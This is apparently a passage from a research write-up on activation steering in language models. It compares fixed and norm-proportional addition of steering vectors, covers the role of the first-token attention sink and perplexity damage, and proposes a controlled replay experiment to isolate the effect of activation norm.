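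The first token's huge entries can matter enormously. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) set such entries to zero where they first appear. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 9.07 to 6,249 in Llama 3.2 1B, but only from 6.38 to 7.09 in Gemma 2 9B. Setting the entries to their average value instead made no difference in either model, so a constant value is enough. Zeroing the entries is far harsher than a 44° turn, which leaves about 71% of each entry (if the steering direction doesn't overlap with them) and is applied three quarters of the way up the network.

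Comparing the Llama models with Gemma 2 9B would be an easy way to test whether turning the sink causes much of the fixed-angle step's extra perplexity. If it does, the perplexity gap between the fixed-angle step and fixed addition should be large in the Llama models and small in Gemma 2 9B.

The target-angle method with a free norm turns the first token, the sink, just as far as the norm-preserving version does, but its perplexity stayed much lower. Turning the sink therefore can't do serious damage by itself, and it can't explain the gap between those two methods. A good alternative explanation for the harm from the fixed-angle step remains that some tokens start close to the steering direction and end up exactly on it.

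It is unclear why restoring the norm lowers scores only slightly after fixed addition but a lot after steering to a target angle, since an ordinary token whose cosine with the steering vector rises from 0 to 0.7 grows by 40% either way. Part of the larger drop may come from the first token. Fixed addition lengthens it by less than 1%, which leaves almost nothing to restore, while steering to a target angle lengthens it by 40%. The wider spread of scores under fixed addition could also explain the difference.

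### What the comparison says about position

These tests provide little evidence about the effect of token position. The continuations consist of generated tokens, whose norms are fairly even in the instruction-tuned models, and TruthfulQA involves no generated text. The problem that proportional addition is meant to solve therefore barely arises in the behavioural tests, except perhaps in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. It does arise in the damage tests, but mainly at one token per passage. Aparin and Gaintseva also average over positions, which would hide any drift along a text.

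The tests also used one random seed and one layer per model. That layer was three quarters of the way through the network, and the norm might have a different effect there than at the halfway point. With 300 MMLU questions, each accuracy figure has a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

No published study seems to compare fixed with proportional addition using the same direction, layer and positions. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* multiplies the coefficient by each token's norm in all four of its additive methods, so it has no fixed version to compare with. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) has the opposite gap: it scales its vectors to a multiple of a layer's average norm and adds the same length everywhere. Vitenko compares proportional addition with random directions of the same relative strength, which tests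 the direction and not the scaling. In Eshraghi and colleagues' comparison of gates, the direction, layer and coefficient are all constant and only the choice of tokens varies. (They also restore the norm and keep the component along the steering direction between 0 and 40, a limit in absolute units that allows a short activation to turn further than a long one.)

Herbster and colleagues come closest to a head-to-head test, comparing three rules for steering along the same direction. They found that fixed addition got sharply worse after small changes in the layer or coefficient, while their threshold rules worked over a wider range. But the threshold rules skip tokens that are already on the right side of the boundary, and none of the three rules corrects for norm.

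### An experiment that would isolate the norm

The test should use identical text in every condition. If each method writes its own text, a difference between methods at token 300 could come from differences in the earlier text. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) finds that the cosine between a text's activations and the vector used to steer it rises with token position. For vectors that weren't used to steer the text, the cosine stays around zero or below. A weaker rise remains after the text is paraphrased, so at least part of the rise probably comes from what the model has written.

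An experimenter could instead take answers that the model wrote without steering and run them through it again under each method. If steering is applied at a single layer, each token then has the same norm and starting score under every method just before the vector is added. The methods should also steer the same positions, not just the same number of tokens, because Zhu and Zhu showed that the coefficient needed to replace one set of positions with another depends on how much attention each position gets.

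To match the doses, the average relative strength should be equal. With n steered tokens of norms r₁ to rₙ, a fixed coefficient matches proportional addition at κ when

α = κ · n / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/rₙ)

α should be κ times the harmonic mean of the norms. For three tokens with norms of 20, 40 and 80 and κ = 0.2, that gives 6.9. The ordinary mean would give 9.3, and fixed addition would look more damaging simply because it was 36% stronger. The first token should stay unsteered and out of this calculation. A separate pair of runs could include it, to measure the damage from steering the attention sink.

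Replay alone would not separate the effect of norm from the effects of other token properties, since a newline and a noun differ in more than their activation norms. The experimenter can change the norm directly by doubling the activations of randomly chosen tokens before adding the vector. Doubling also halves the relative size of what later layers write, so the control is the same doubling without steering. Fixed addition should rotate the doubled activations about half as far as before, while proportional addition should rotate them just as far.

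The tests would naturally measure how much next-token probability moves to words that express the concept, and how far the whole distribution moves from the unsteered one. Results should be broken down by position, norm and starting score. If the effect under fixed addition falls as the norm rises, and proportional addition removes that trend, norms matter for behaviour. If the effect still changes with position under proportional addition, something other than the norm is causing that change.

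Two further controls could help find it. Replaying the text with an unsteered cache, as in Vitenko's replay, leaves only the vector added at the current token. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) offers a more selective control, which records attention weights during an unsteered run and substitutes them in the steered run on the same input. Steering can then still change the values that attention reads, but not how attention is distributed across tokens.

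Most instruction-tuned models are poor subjects for this experiment, because a 12% difference in norm changes the relative strength by only about 12%, which would take a great many tokens to detect in the probabilities. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, or Gemma 2 9B steered on its prompts, would give a clearer result. Letting the models write freely under the same settings would be worthwhile only after that, to see whether a difference at single tokens grows or disappears over a whole answer.
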